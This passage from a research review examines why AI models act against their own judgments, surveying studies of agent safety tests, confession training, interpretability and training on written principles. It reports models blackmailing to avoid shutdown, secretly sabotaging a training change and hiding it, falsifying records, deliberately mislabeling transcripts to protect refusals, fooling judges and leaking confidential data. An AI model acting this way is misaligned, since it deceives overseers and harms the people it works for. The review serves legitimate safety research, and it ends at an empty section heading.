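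These figures probably overstate the gap. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The execution test also used only situations in which an agent had already taken a risky action. An automated judge found risky actions in 524 (56%) of the original 934 runs, so safe behavior was much more common before Tang and colleagues selected the cases.

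They then tried two ways of helping the agents. One was to add detailed safety guidelines to the prompt. The other was to have the same model describe the situation in general terms and check each proposed action before the agent carried it out. If the check found a risk, the agent had to try again. The pass rates on the execution test included these:

| Model | No help | Safety guidelines | Check before acting |
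|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Average of eight models | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

Quick improvement without further training is the sign of failed control. GPT-4o-mini's results fit this especially well, because general guidelines helped it much less than a check just before it acted. The agents also didn't become safer simply by doing less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's helpfulness score rose from 0.99 out of 3 to 1.52 with the guidelines and 1.45 with the check. If a pull toward finishing the job had caused the unsafe behavior, one would expect the gains in safety to have reduced helpfulness.

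However, the guidelines not only reminded the agents of what they knew but also gave them a clearer standard, which may explain part of the improvement. An agent told only to complete a task may reasonably infer that it shouldn't keep stopping to ask permission, and the guidelines contradicted that inference.

Tang and colleagues say the causes remain unclear, but they suspect that models learn safety mostly in conversations and don't fully apply it when using tools. This would be a missing skill and an example of use specificity. It could explain some of the failures that remained after prompting, but not why a prompt alone helped some models so much.

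### Training a model to confess

o3 admitted that its plan was cheating when METR asked. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training models to make such admissions reliably. After giving its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a second text that listed the instructions it should have followed and stated whether it had followed them. In training, this confession earned a reward only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the main answer. The model could therefore cheat, keep the reward for cheating, and earn another by admitting it.

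In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure. It then labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although some of the labels were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across OpenAI's tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, not just those that broke instructions. If the model broke instructions in 20% of its answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations (4.4/20). Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake, so in those cases it wasn't acting against a correct judgment.

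OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool this judge in its main answers, but its confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate. By the end of training, the confessions reported nearly all the model's violations.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a calculation. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge. Cheating then earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but it is easy for the model to show how it cheated and for the judge to check. If an honest confession succeeds more than half the time, it earns more reward than a lie.

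This is good evidence that rewards can make what a model does differ from what it can report. The model and the judge were the same in both parts, but one part rewarded fooling the judge and the other rewarded honesty. The model's difficulty writing sentences of the right length also contributed, since without it the model would have gained less from giving false counts.

The experiment doesn't show whether practice in judging one's own work improves the work, because cheating in the main answer was rewarded throughout. OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it. We also can't assume that an untrained model can already recognize everything that a trained one confesses. Barak and colleagues found that models were more often explicitly unsure before training whether they had behaved badly.

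### From blackmail to mislabeling

*Agentic misalignment* means that a model working as an agent pursues its own aims against the instructions of the people it works for. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that the model would soon be taken offline and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*.

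This figure alone doesn't establish a gap between judgment and behavior, since it doesn't show what Claude would have said about blackmail. The instruction about goals may also have encouraged the blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the blackmail test, partly through further training. The unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone, but it did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. Its good behavior may therefore depend partly on suspecting that it is being tested.

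In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures by building simulated workplaces in which another model played the people. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per model. They adjusted the scenarios until they found bad behavior in particular models, so the rates of bad behavior can't be used to rank models fairly.

In one scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to send investors a notice saying that $180,000 is left to distribute. The company's files show a $35,000 payment to the founder and a note from a lawyer telling him not to send the notice without her approval. Gemini 3 Flash recognized the problem, writing "Red flag!" in its reasoning and noting that it might be covering something up, but it sent the notice anyway. A tendency to do what the user asks would explain this, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its action.

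GPT-5.5's failures, by contrast, look like failures of control. In one run, it sent the notice and later removed the payment from a company file without ever mentioning a problem. In another, it recognized that the figure would mislead investors and refused. It evidently could recognize the problem but didn't always use that ability. But the conversations differed, so the warning signs may have been clearer in the second run.

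Models varied as much here as in Gray Swan's tests. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a planned change to a model's training. It secretly replaced a file so that the change would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. When questioned directly, it admitted that it had hidden its actions "to avoid detection". It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, compared with one of 220 for the other models. But in 12 of its 20 runs it mentioned that the situation might be a test, so it may not have treated the sabotage as real.

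Lynch and colleagues' experiment on labeling gives stronger evidence about causes. They showed Claude models 18 transcripts in which another Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to label the transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant" with the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what the prompt said about how developers would use the labels. The shares of wrong labels, each from 90 attempts, were these:

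| Stated use of the labels | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Train models against behavior labeled "non-compliant" | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| None stated | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| Train models against behavior labeled "compliant" | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Opus 4.8 usually gave the wrong label when the correct one would discourage refusals. It could clearly label correctly, since it rarely made mistakes when the correct label would not discourage them. In one case, Mythos Preview correctly wrote in its reasoning that a literal answer would be "non-compliant" and then answered "compliant".

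As with the children's stickers, the gap grew when acting on the norm meant giving something up. The models sacrificed accuracy to protect refusals that they considered right, so they broke one norm for the sake of another. Training presumably produced this motive too, but it differs from the habit of chasing high scores that METR describes in o3.

Some of the errors came from a loose definition that let a judge count an ethical refusal as compliance with some higher rule. With a stricter definition, Mythos Preview mislabeled only 6.7% of the transcripts, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of its attempts, mostly because it refused to choose. A separate test used the original definition and let the judges formally decline to give a label. Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 4.4% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 16.7% of the time. They could have avoided both the lie and the consequence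 by declining, so neither a forced choice nor a missing skill explains these wrong labels well.

A model can also make a commitment and then break it. In a scenario about a misleading safety report, Claude Opus 4.5 raised its concern with the company's leaders and accepted their answer: "I respect that the call is yours to make." It later tried to email outside auditors. When that failed, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her write a message to outside researchers. By then a colleague had resigned and the relevant files had disappeared, so it may have changed its mind for a reason rather than simply lost control.

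In one run of the same scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to give the employee its observations because it had promised to drop the matter. But in three of its 20 runs, it sent confidential information outside the company without permission, so the refusal would have been a poor basis for predicting what it did in those three.

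## Whether judging and generating use different parts of the network

A model that calls its own plan cheating and then carries it out might be using one part of its network to judge and another to act. Neuropsychologists can test such ideas in people only when injury or disease happens to affect the right part of the brain, but researchers can read an open model's internal activity, retrain one part of its network or switch a part off. They have found specialized parts, but nobody appears to have shown that judging conduct and producing it depend on different parts.

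### Attention, MLPs and probes

A language model is a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer updates these lists. These numbers make up the model's internal activity.

Attention layers carry information from one token to another. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the network needs attention to connect "are" with "keys". An attention layer contains two sets of weights, called projections. The query-key projections determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and the value-output projections determine what information to take from them. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each token's list of numbers separately.

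A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. For example, a researcher can record the activity while a model reads 1,000 statements, half of them true, and train a probe to tell the true ones from the false. If the probe also works on new statements, the activity contains information about truth. The model may still not use that information, since the probe that reads it is a separate program.

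### Training one part at a time

In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart to the human double dissociation between declarative and procedural memory. They gave a small model with 25 million parameters one declarative task and one procedural task.

For the declarative task, the model memorized random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information (2¹¹ = 2,048), and no rule could help predict it. The researchers compared the model's predictions with random guessing to measure how many bits it had stored.

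For the procedural task, the model explored graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbors of the starting point before moving further out, while depth-first search follows one path as far as possible before turning back. The model listed each line it followed, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The test graphs were new, so the model couldn't rely on memorized answers.

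Peng and colleagues first trained the whole model on random sequences and breadth-first search. Then they froze everything except one part, and trained that part on either depth-first search or new sequences. The results were these:

| Part trained | Accuracy on depth-first search | Old sequence memory kept after learning that search | New sequence memory, in bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
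| Query-key | about 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 |
| Value-output | about 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 |
| MLPs | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 |
| MLPs, training only as many parameters as in query-key | 86.1–86.5% | 26–39% | 2.60–2.70 |

The first and last columns have the form of a double dissociation. The query-key projections learned the new search better than the MLPs did but learned new sequences less well.

The middle column shows a more surprising result. Retraining the value-output projections destroyed more memory than retraining the MLPs, which is the opposite of what one might expect if the MLPs are the best place to store sequences. To find out why, the researchers reset one part of a trained model to random values, retrained the whole model on a tenth of its sequences, and tested it on the rest. One random sequence gives no information about another, so anything the model recovered must have survived in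 the parts they hadn't reset.

When the model had relatively little to store, it recovered 42% of this memory after a reset of the query-key projections, 35% after a reset of the value-output projections, and none after a reset of the MLPs. The MLPs apparently held the sequences, and attention helped retrieve them, though recovery fell below 5% in every case when the model had more to store. Access was also easy to preserve. Mixing 1% of the old sequences into the search training raised the share of old memory the model kept from 19% to 76% when the value-output projections changed, but only from 28% to 56% when the MLPs changed.

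The search skill showed the opposite pattern. The model relearned breadth-first search fastest after its MLPs were reset and slowest after all its attention layers were reset.

### How much the split proves

The 0.7-point difference on the search task is small, but it probably understates attention's advantage, because the MLPs had almost four times as many trainable parameters as the query-key projections. With equal parameter counts, the difference is about five points. Even so, the MLPs clearly could learn to search, and the attention projections could store sequences.

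Removing any one part of the trained model destroyed both abilities, whereas a patient with amnesia loses one and keeps the other. The experiment measures which part learns a task best when the others can't change. As Davies warned about brain injuries, two tasks can depend on the same components to different degrees.

Peng and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model. After training on predicting what a program would output, the query-key projections reached 29.4% and the MLPs reached 21.1%. When they trained on new facts instead, the MLPs let the model recall 92.2% of them, and the query-key projections only 1.0%. But the MLPs have more than ten times as many parameters as the query-key projections, which could explain much of the difference in learning facts but not why the MLPs did worse on programs. The program result is therefore the stronger evidence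 here.

Memorizing random tokens is also very different from evaluating conduct. To check a legal brief for invented cases, a model has to recall which cases exist and compare them with those in the brief. Writing the brief also requires both recall and step-by-step work. Even if MLPs did all the storing and attention did all the step-by-step work, that division would not separate judging from acting.

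### Checking a sum too early

A better comparison has the model judge and produce the same thing. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this with sums of two single-digit numbers. Four small models all correctly completed sums such as 5 + 8. The models also judged worked solutions, some with a mistake, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

The models were bad at noticing a wrong number that appeared in both places. When given pairs of solutions, one with this kind of mistake and one without, Qwen2.5-1.5B classified only about 12% of the pairs correctly. When the wrong number appeared only once, it classified around 60% correctly.

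To find the components responsible for the verdict, the researchers estimated how it would change if they copied internal activity from one version of a problem into another. The verdict depended heavily on certain attention heads, the small units that make up an attention layer. These heads compared the two written numbers and responded to whether they matched. They were in the lower and middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum, 13, only from higher layers, so the network did the check before it had computed the sum.

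Bertolazzi and colleagues then copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1. The model's accuracy on the repeated mistakes rose by about 81 points, which is strong evidence that it had computed the right information, but too late in the network to use it.

This is the clearest case of judging and producing happening in different parts of the network, though it covers only tiny sums and small models. These models could add but not check, which is the reverse of the gap that makes models misbehave. The result also doesn't require two kinds of knowledge, because the model checks the sum before the correct total is available. If it wrote out the sum again before giving its verdict, it should have the answer in time.

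### Needing a tool and calling one

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied an agent's decision to answer directly or call a tool. They gave four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions. They first had each model try every question ten times without a tool. If a model failed a question even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question.

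The models often called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one when they needed it. The rate of these mismatches ranged from 26.5% to 54.0% across models on arithmetic, and from 30.8% to 41.8% on factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone, which wastes a little time but does not produce wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B made the more serious error of not calling the calculator for 1,559 problems on which it needed one.

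Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. Both often worked. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and the two directions should be similar if the model acts on its need for the tool. On arithmetic, they were partly aligned in the middle layers of the Qwen models. But in the late layers at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer, they were nearly at right angles, so a change along one direction has almost no effect on the other probe's output. The researchers found the same in a 70-billion-parameter model.

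Cheng and colleagues also traced individual questions through the network. In most of the mismatches, the first probe correctly indicated whether the model needed the tool, and the model then did the opposite, even when the probe's reading was very confident. They conclude that the models usually recognize what they need but fail to act on it.

The angle is weak evidence, because two random directions among thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The partial alignment earlier in the network makes the later separation more informative. A bigger problem is that the first probe may not be measuring recognition at all. Long sums are harder than short ones, and any network that processes a sum will contain information about its length, so a probe could predict failure from length alone. Cheng and colleagues note that the probe worked less well on factual questions, where the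 wording gives few clues to difficulty. They could make models call a tool, or stop them from calling one, by changing activity along the second probe's direction. They had no such test for the first probe, and they describe that evidence as correlational.

Whatever the first probe detected, it was useful for deciding when to call the calculator. When the researchers let the probe make that decision for Qwen3-8B, mismatches on new problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found that probes could predict the need for a tool in six models. Given one question that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probes ranked the one that needed a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time.

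But the models could not state what the probes detected. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models whether they needed a tool, their yes-or-no answers were barely related to the actual need, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every factual question. So this isn't a judgment-behavior gap as defined at the start, because the models' evaluative judgments were poor too.

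A model's verdicts, like its actions, are outputs, and both can fail to reflect information the network contains. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied models that act as judges by comparing other models' answers. It reports that a probe on a judge's internal activity identified the better answer more reliably than the judge's verdicts did.

Other work, which Cheng and colleagues mention, suggests that models represent the recognition of harm separately from the decision to decline a request.

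### Facts that a model holds but doesn't express

If a network can contain information that never reaches its answers, a model might know a fact and be almost unable to produce it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models on about 1,700 factual questions. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. Then they compared three ways of ranking the answers: by how likely the model was to write each one, by how likely it was to call each one true, and by a probe's score.

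One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a 76% chance and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities of writing each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, its true-or-false verdicts did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

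Across all the questions, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best other method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it in 1,000 attempts. The true-or-false verdicts also scored higher than the writing probabilities in every test, so these models judged facts better than they generated them.

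The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions but didn't train the models to judge answers. A little training in judging might make some of the hidden knowledge show up in the models' verdicts. But the probe's training excluded the facts in the test, so it can't have learned the answers during training.

Researchers at Google explain such cases as failures of recall. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, August 2026) describes tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer questions about it without the passage, including reversed ones. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first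 gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them directly and still missed 11–12% when they could reason first. Calderon and Yona conclude that recall now limits the best models' accuracy more than storage does.

The definitions make the gap look larger than it is. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed *either* of two tests, but as known only if it passed *all* of four tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would be counted as encoding 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), even if its storage and recall were equally good.

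The reversed questions give better evidence. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost all the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to write the answer. When they could choose from a list, the reversed questions were no harder. The models could evidently recognize answers that they couldn't recall. However, the researchers tested only what the models wrote, so their results can't show whether recognition and recall happen in different parts of the network.

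Judging and generating may not need to use different parts of the network. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training texts stated the facts but contained no questions or answers about them. The models learned to verify a fact before they could generate it, and when they trained on something else, they forgot how to generate it sooner than how to verify it. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both versions as correct.

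A single store of facts could produce all of this. Suppose a model accepts any cure whose link to the disease is stronger than 0.3, but names only the cure with the strongest link. If the old cure's link has a strength of 0.5 and the new cure's link 0.8, the model will accept both but name only the new one. Likewise, a weakly learned fact might have a strong enough link for the model to accept it, but the model would give a different answer if that answer's link were stronger.

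### What would show a true dissociation

The model that invents court cases can often spot them in other people's briefs. To show that it uses different parts of its network for judging and generating, a researcher would have to find two components. Switching off the first should stop the model from spotting invented cases without making it invent more. Switching off the second should make it invent more cases without making it worse at spotting them. Both tests should use the same kinds of cases, and switching off random components of the same size should not have the same effects. The first component should also do more than put the verdict into words, because switching off a part that only writes "Yes" or "No" could make the model fail the spotting test even if it could still recognize invented cases.

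Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, come close to finding the first component. They studied five models that rated texts from 1 to 5 or gave verdicts such as yes or no. The two formats can give conflicting results. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In both formats, the models relied on shared components in the middle and later layers, and separate components then turned the result into a number or a word.

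In four of the models, judgment collapsed when the researchers switched off shared components, but knowledge declined less than when they switched off random ones. Qwen2.5-14B's score on a test of clinical knowledge fell from 88% to 85%, while switching off random components lowered it to 63% on average. Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Its score fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% when random components were switched off, so its judgment seems to share components with its knowledge.

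But answering medical questions isn't the behavior these models were judging. A closer test would be to check whether a model that can no longer rate sentences for grammar can still write grammatical ones. Researchers also still haven't found the second component, whose loss would make a model behave worse but judge as well as before.

For some tasks, it may be impossible to separate judging from producing completely. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a model trained on puzzles such as making 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model tries one combination after another, marking each as wrong until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, which it marks "this works". Switching off as few as three of its 576 attention heads stopped it from recognizing a correct solution. The model normally ends its search when it recognizes one, so without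 that judgment it can write down the right combination and fail to stop.

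## Training on written principles and its effect on behavior

A developer who wants a model to stop inventing court cases can train it on examples of honest briefs. The developer can also train it on articles that explain why the model never invents cases. Models do somewhat better with such articles than Ryle's chess pupil did with maxims, all of which he memorized while still playing badly. Training on descriptions of a behavior sometimes leads a model to perform it, and more often makes the behavior easier to teach with examples. But a few contrary examples can undo these effects while the model continues to endorse the principle.

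### Reading about a chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) devised the original test in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven made-up chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The descriptions included no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then gave the model a prompt containing Pangolin's name and a question in English, with no mention of German. To pass, the model had to reply in German without writing out any reasoning first. They call this *out-of-context reasoning*, which means using a fact from training that the prompt does not supply.

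The researchers first trained GPT-3 on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot. It then got at most 6% of the answers right across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before training, a difference they attributed to noise. When they used 300 different wordings instead, it scored 17%. They don't know why the variety helped, but a model that sees only one sentence may learn to predict its exact words without connecting them to anything else.

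Larger models did better at acting on the descriptions, although even the smallest could learn to recall them almost perfectly. Part of the small models' trouble was a lack of skill, because they also did worse at the tasks when the instructions were in the prompt. GPT-3 could already write German, so it only had to learn from the description when to do so. A description is less likely to be enough when the model lacks the skill.

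Training on descriptions of a behavior can also change what a model learns from rewards. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small model for writing positive film reviews, with about ten times the reward for answering in German. The prompt was again in English and named Pangolin. Models trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, while models trained without them never discovered the larger reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model produces at least occasionally, and the descriptions seem to have made the model try answering in German.

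Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar effect when training on examples instead of rewards. They first trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, including Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained this model and an ordinary GPT-4o for seven rounds on answers with increasing proportions of these words. The model trained on the descriptions reached 50% words beginning with vowels after four rounds, while the ordinary model took all seven.

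This evidence is limited because Axolotl was the only chatbot tested this way, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no benefit. Training on the descriptions also made the model's answers shorter, which may have affected the result. A better comparison would have been a model trained on descriptions of a different chatbot.

### Two lessons from the same cheese

Some developers write a document that sets out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching models such a document before showing them how to follow it. The method adds a stage between the initial training on general text and the fine-tuning on demonstrations. In this stage, the model trains on a large collection of machine-written documents that discuss the spec. This is a form of *synthetic-document training*, which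 uses machine-written texts that describe facts, principles or characters but don't demonstrate the task.

Demonstrations rarely show the reason for an action, a problem the method is meant to solve. Someone who always picks cream cheese over Brie may want cheap food, want American food, or just dislike Brie. A model trained on these choices could learn any of these preferences.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by a concern for affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then favored cheaper things in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Models trained on the documents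 but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with six models and a stricter test. Suppose the documents alone make a model's answers 10 points more pro-American, and the cheese conversations alone make them 5 points more so. The two together must then add more than 15 points to support the claim that the documents change what the model learns from the conversations. A total of 15 would mean the documents had only added their own effect.

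Across six models and two values, the extra effect was clear in six of 12 cases, marginal in one, and absent in five. Llama had the largest effect for pro-American values, at 16 points, but none for affordability. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent. They trained each version only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance, but the cheese result clearly doesn't hold for every model.

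### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues also tried their method on the agentic misalignment test, with an email agent that could do harm to avoid being replaced. For this they wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were simple conversations with no tools or company emails. The rates of harmful behavior were these:

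| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues' claim that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the two together holds for Qwen2.5 but not for Qwen3, where most of the effect came from the demonstrations. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, Qwen2.5's rate was 47.9% with demonstrations alone and 3.3% with both, which confirms the original result. Adding documents made little difference for Qwen3, whose rates were 14.0% and 10.7%.

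With the documents, the models also needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as many demonstrations to get the same result. But Qwen3 reached nearly zero without any documents when it was trained on enough demonstrations that included reasoning. So on this test, the documents may replace demonstrations more than they add something that demonstrations can't.

The way the spec presented its rules also mattered. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify doing harm, and Qwen2.5 reasoned this way 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that these explanations made little difference when later reinforcement learning rewarded a model for breaking its rules. The models learned to break them whichever version they had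 studied.

### Advice to other people

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in tests where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, which did these things in an average of 22% of runs.

They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which Claude faced a similar temptation and resisted. This was close to practicing for the test itself, yet it lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples by temporarily instructing Claude to be honest, work openly and think about its ethical obligations. Claude resisted the temptation in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained why. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and a set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%. (The instruction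 may have changed more than the explanations, so we can't credit the reasons with the whole improvement.)

In another set of examples, the user faced the temptation and Claude gave advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act more often without human approval. Claude declines to name a new limit and asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the best examples of Claude resisting temptation.

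This counts against strong use specificity, the claim that practice in one use of knowledge barely helps with another. Claude had practiced advising other people, and the test measured what it did when its own position was at stake. Training on the advice worked as well as training on examples of resisting temptation, with about 1/28 as much text. If use specificity were strong, the examples should have helped much more.

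A weaker form of use specificity still holds. Pennington and colleagues thought that practice in reading code also enriched the facts people use to write it, and training on good advice may likewise teach a model facts and reasons that help it act. Advising and acting also have more in common than it seems. After the advice training, Claude approached the blackmail test by writing out five options, rejecting blackmail as manipulative and deciding to accept its replacement, so it was in effect advising itself before it acted. Similarly, people who switched between two similar text editors kept most of their skill because they made the same decisions in both. Testing Claude without letting it write anything before acting could show how much its behavior depends on this self-advice.

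Practice in giving advice was not enough by itself, either. To produce the training examples, Claude compared each of its answers with the relevant part of the constitution and then rewrote the answer. When the researchers skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Giving advice also involves writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice in giving verdicts alone would improve behavior too.

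### Reciting a constitution

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of these, combined with ordinary chat training, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. So training on such texts can change behavior without demonstrations of the task. The stories do more than state principles, though, because they show an AI behaving well.

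Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it, so they compared models trained on different collections of documents. The models that recalled more of the constitution also gave answers closer to it when asked open-ended questions, and they blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had internalized the text to some extent.

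The correlation between recall and behavior doesn't establish that better recall causes better behavior, because the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could improve each separately. Comparing models trained on the same amount would be more informative.

The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This was still true of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training included these methods. Kutasov and colleagues take it as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character in the documents. To show why this would matter, Berglund and colleagues imagine that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realizes that he is Brad Pitt. A model could likewise know that Claude never blackmails anyone and not apply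 this to itself. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

### When the effect fades

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added millions of documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining data. They described situations to the model and had it choose between a good and a bad action. It chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. In situations the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The effect shrank after ordinary chat training but persisted.

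Choosing between two written options is closer to judging an act than to performing one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect extends to behavior. The researchers trained three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The first copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, the second trained on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and the third trained on neither set. The researchers then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and other problems.

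On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order. In most of the chat tests, the copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad AIs behaved about equally well. When they differed from the third copy, both did better, so the benefit may have come from training on text about AIs at all, whether good or bad. In tests where the models worked as agents, such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

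This seems to contradict the results from Anthropic, but the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Documents | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | Demonstrations of following the spec |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AIs | General chat; in some runs also good examples and reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
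| OpenAI | Stories and mock articles about AIs in general | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training |

OpenAI left out safety training on purpose, so its experiment tested the effect of training on documents alone. Li and colleagues also found that this did much less than training on documents and then on demonstrations. OpenAI's documents described what various AIs did, while Claude's described the character it was supposed to have. Kutasov and colleagues report that the effect of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior and so pushed in the same direction as the documents, which OpenAI's training didn't. The two studies agree on blackmail, one of the few tests in which OpenAI's model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the copy trained on documents about bad ones.

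### Endorsing a rule and following another

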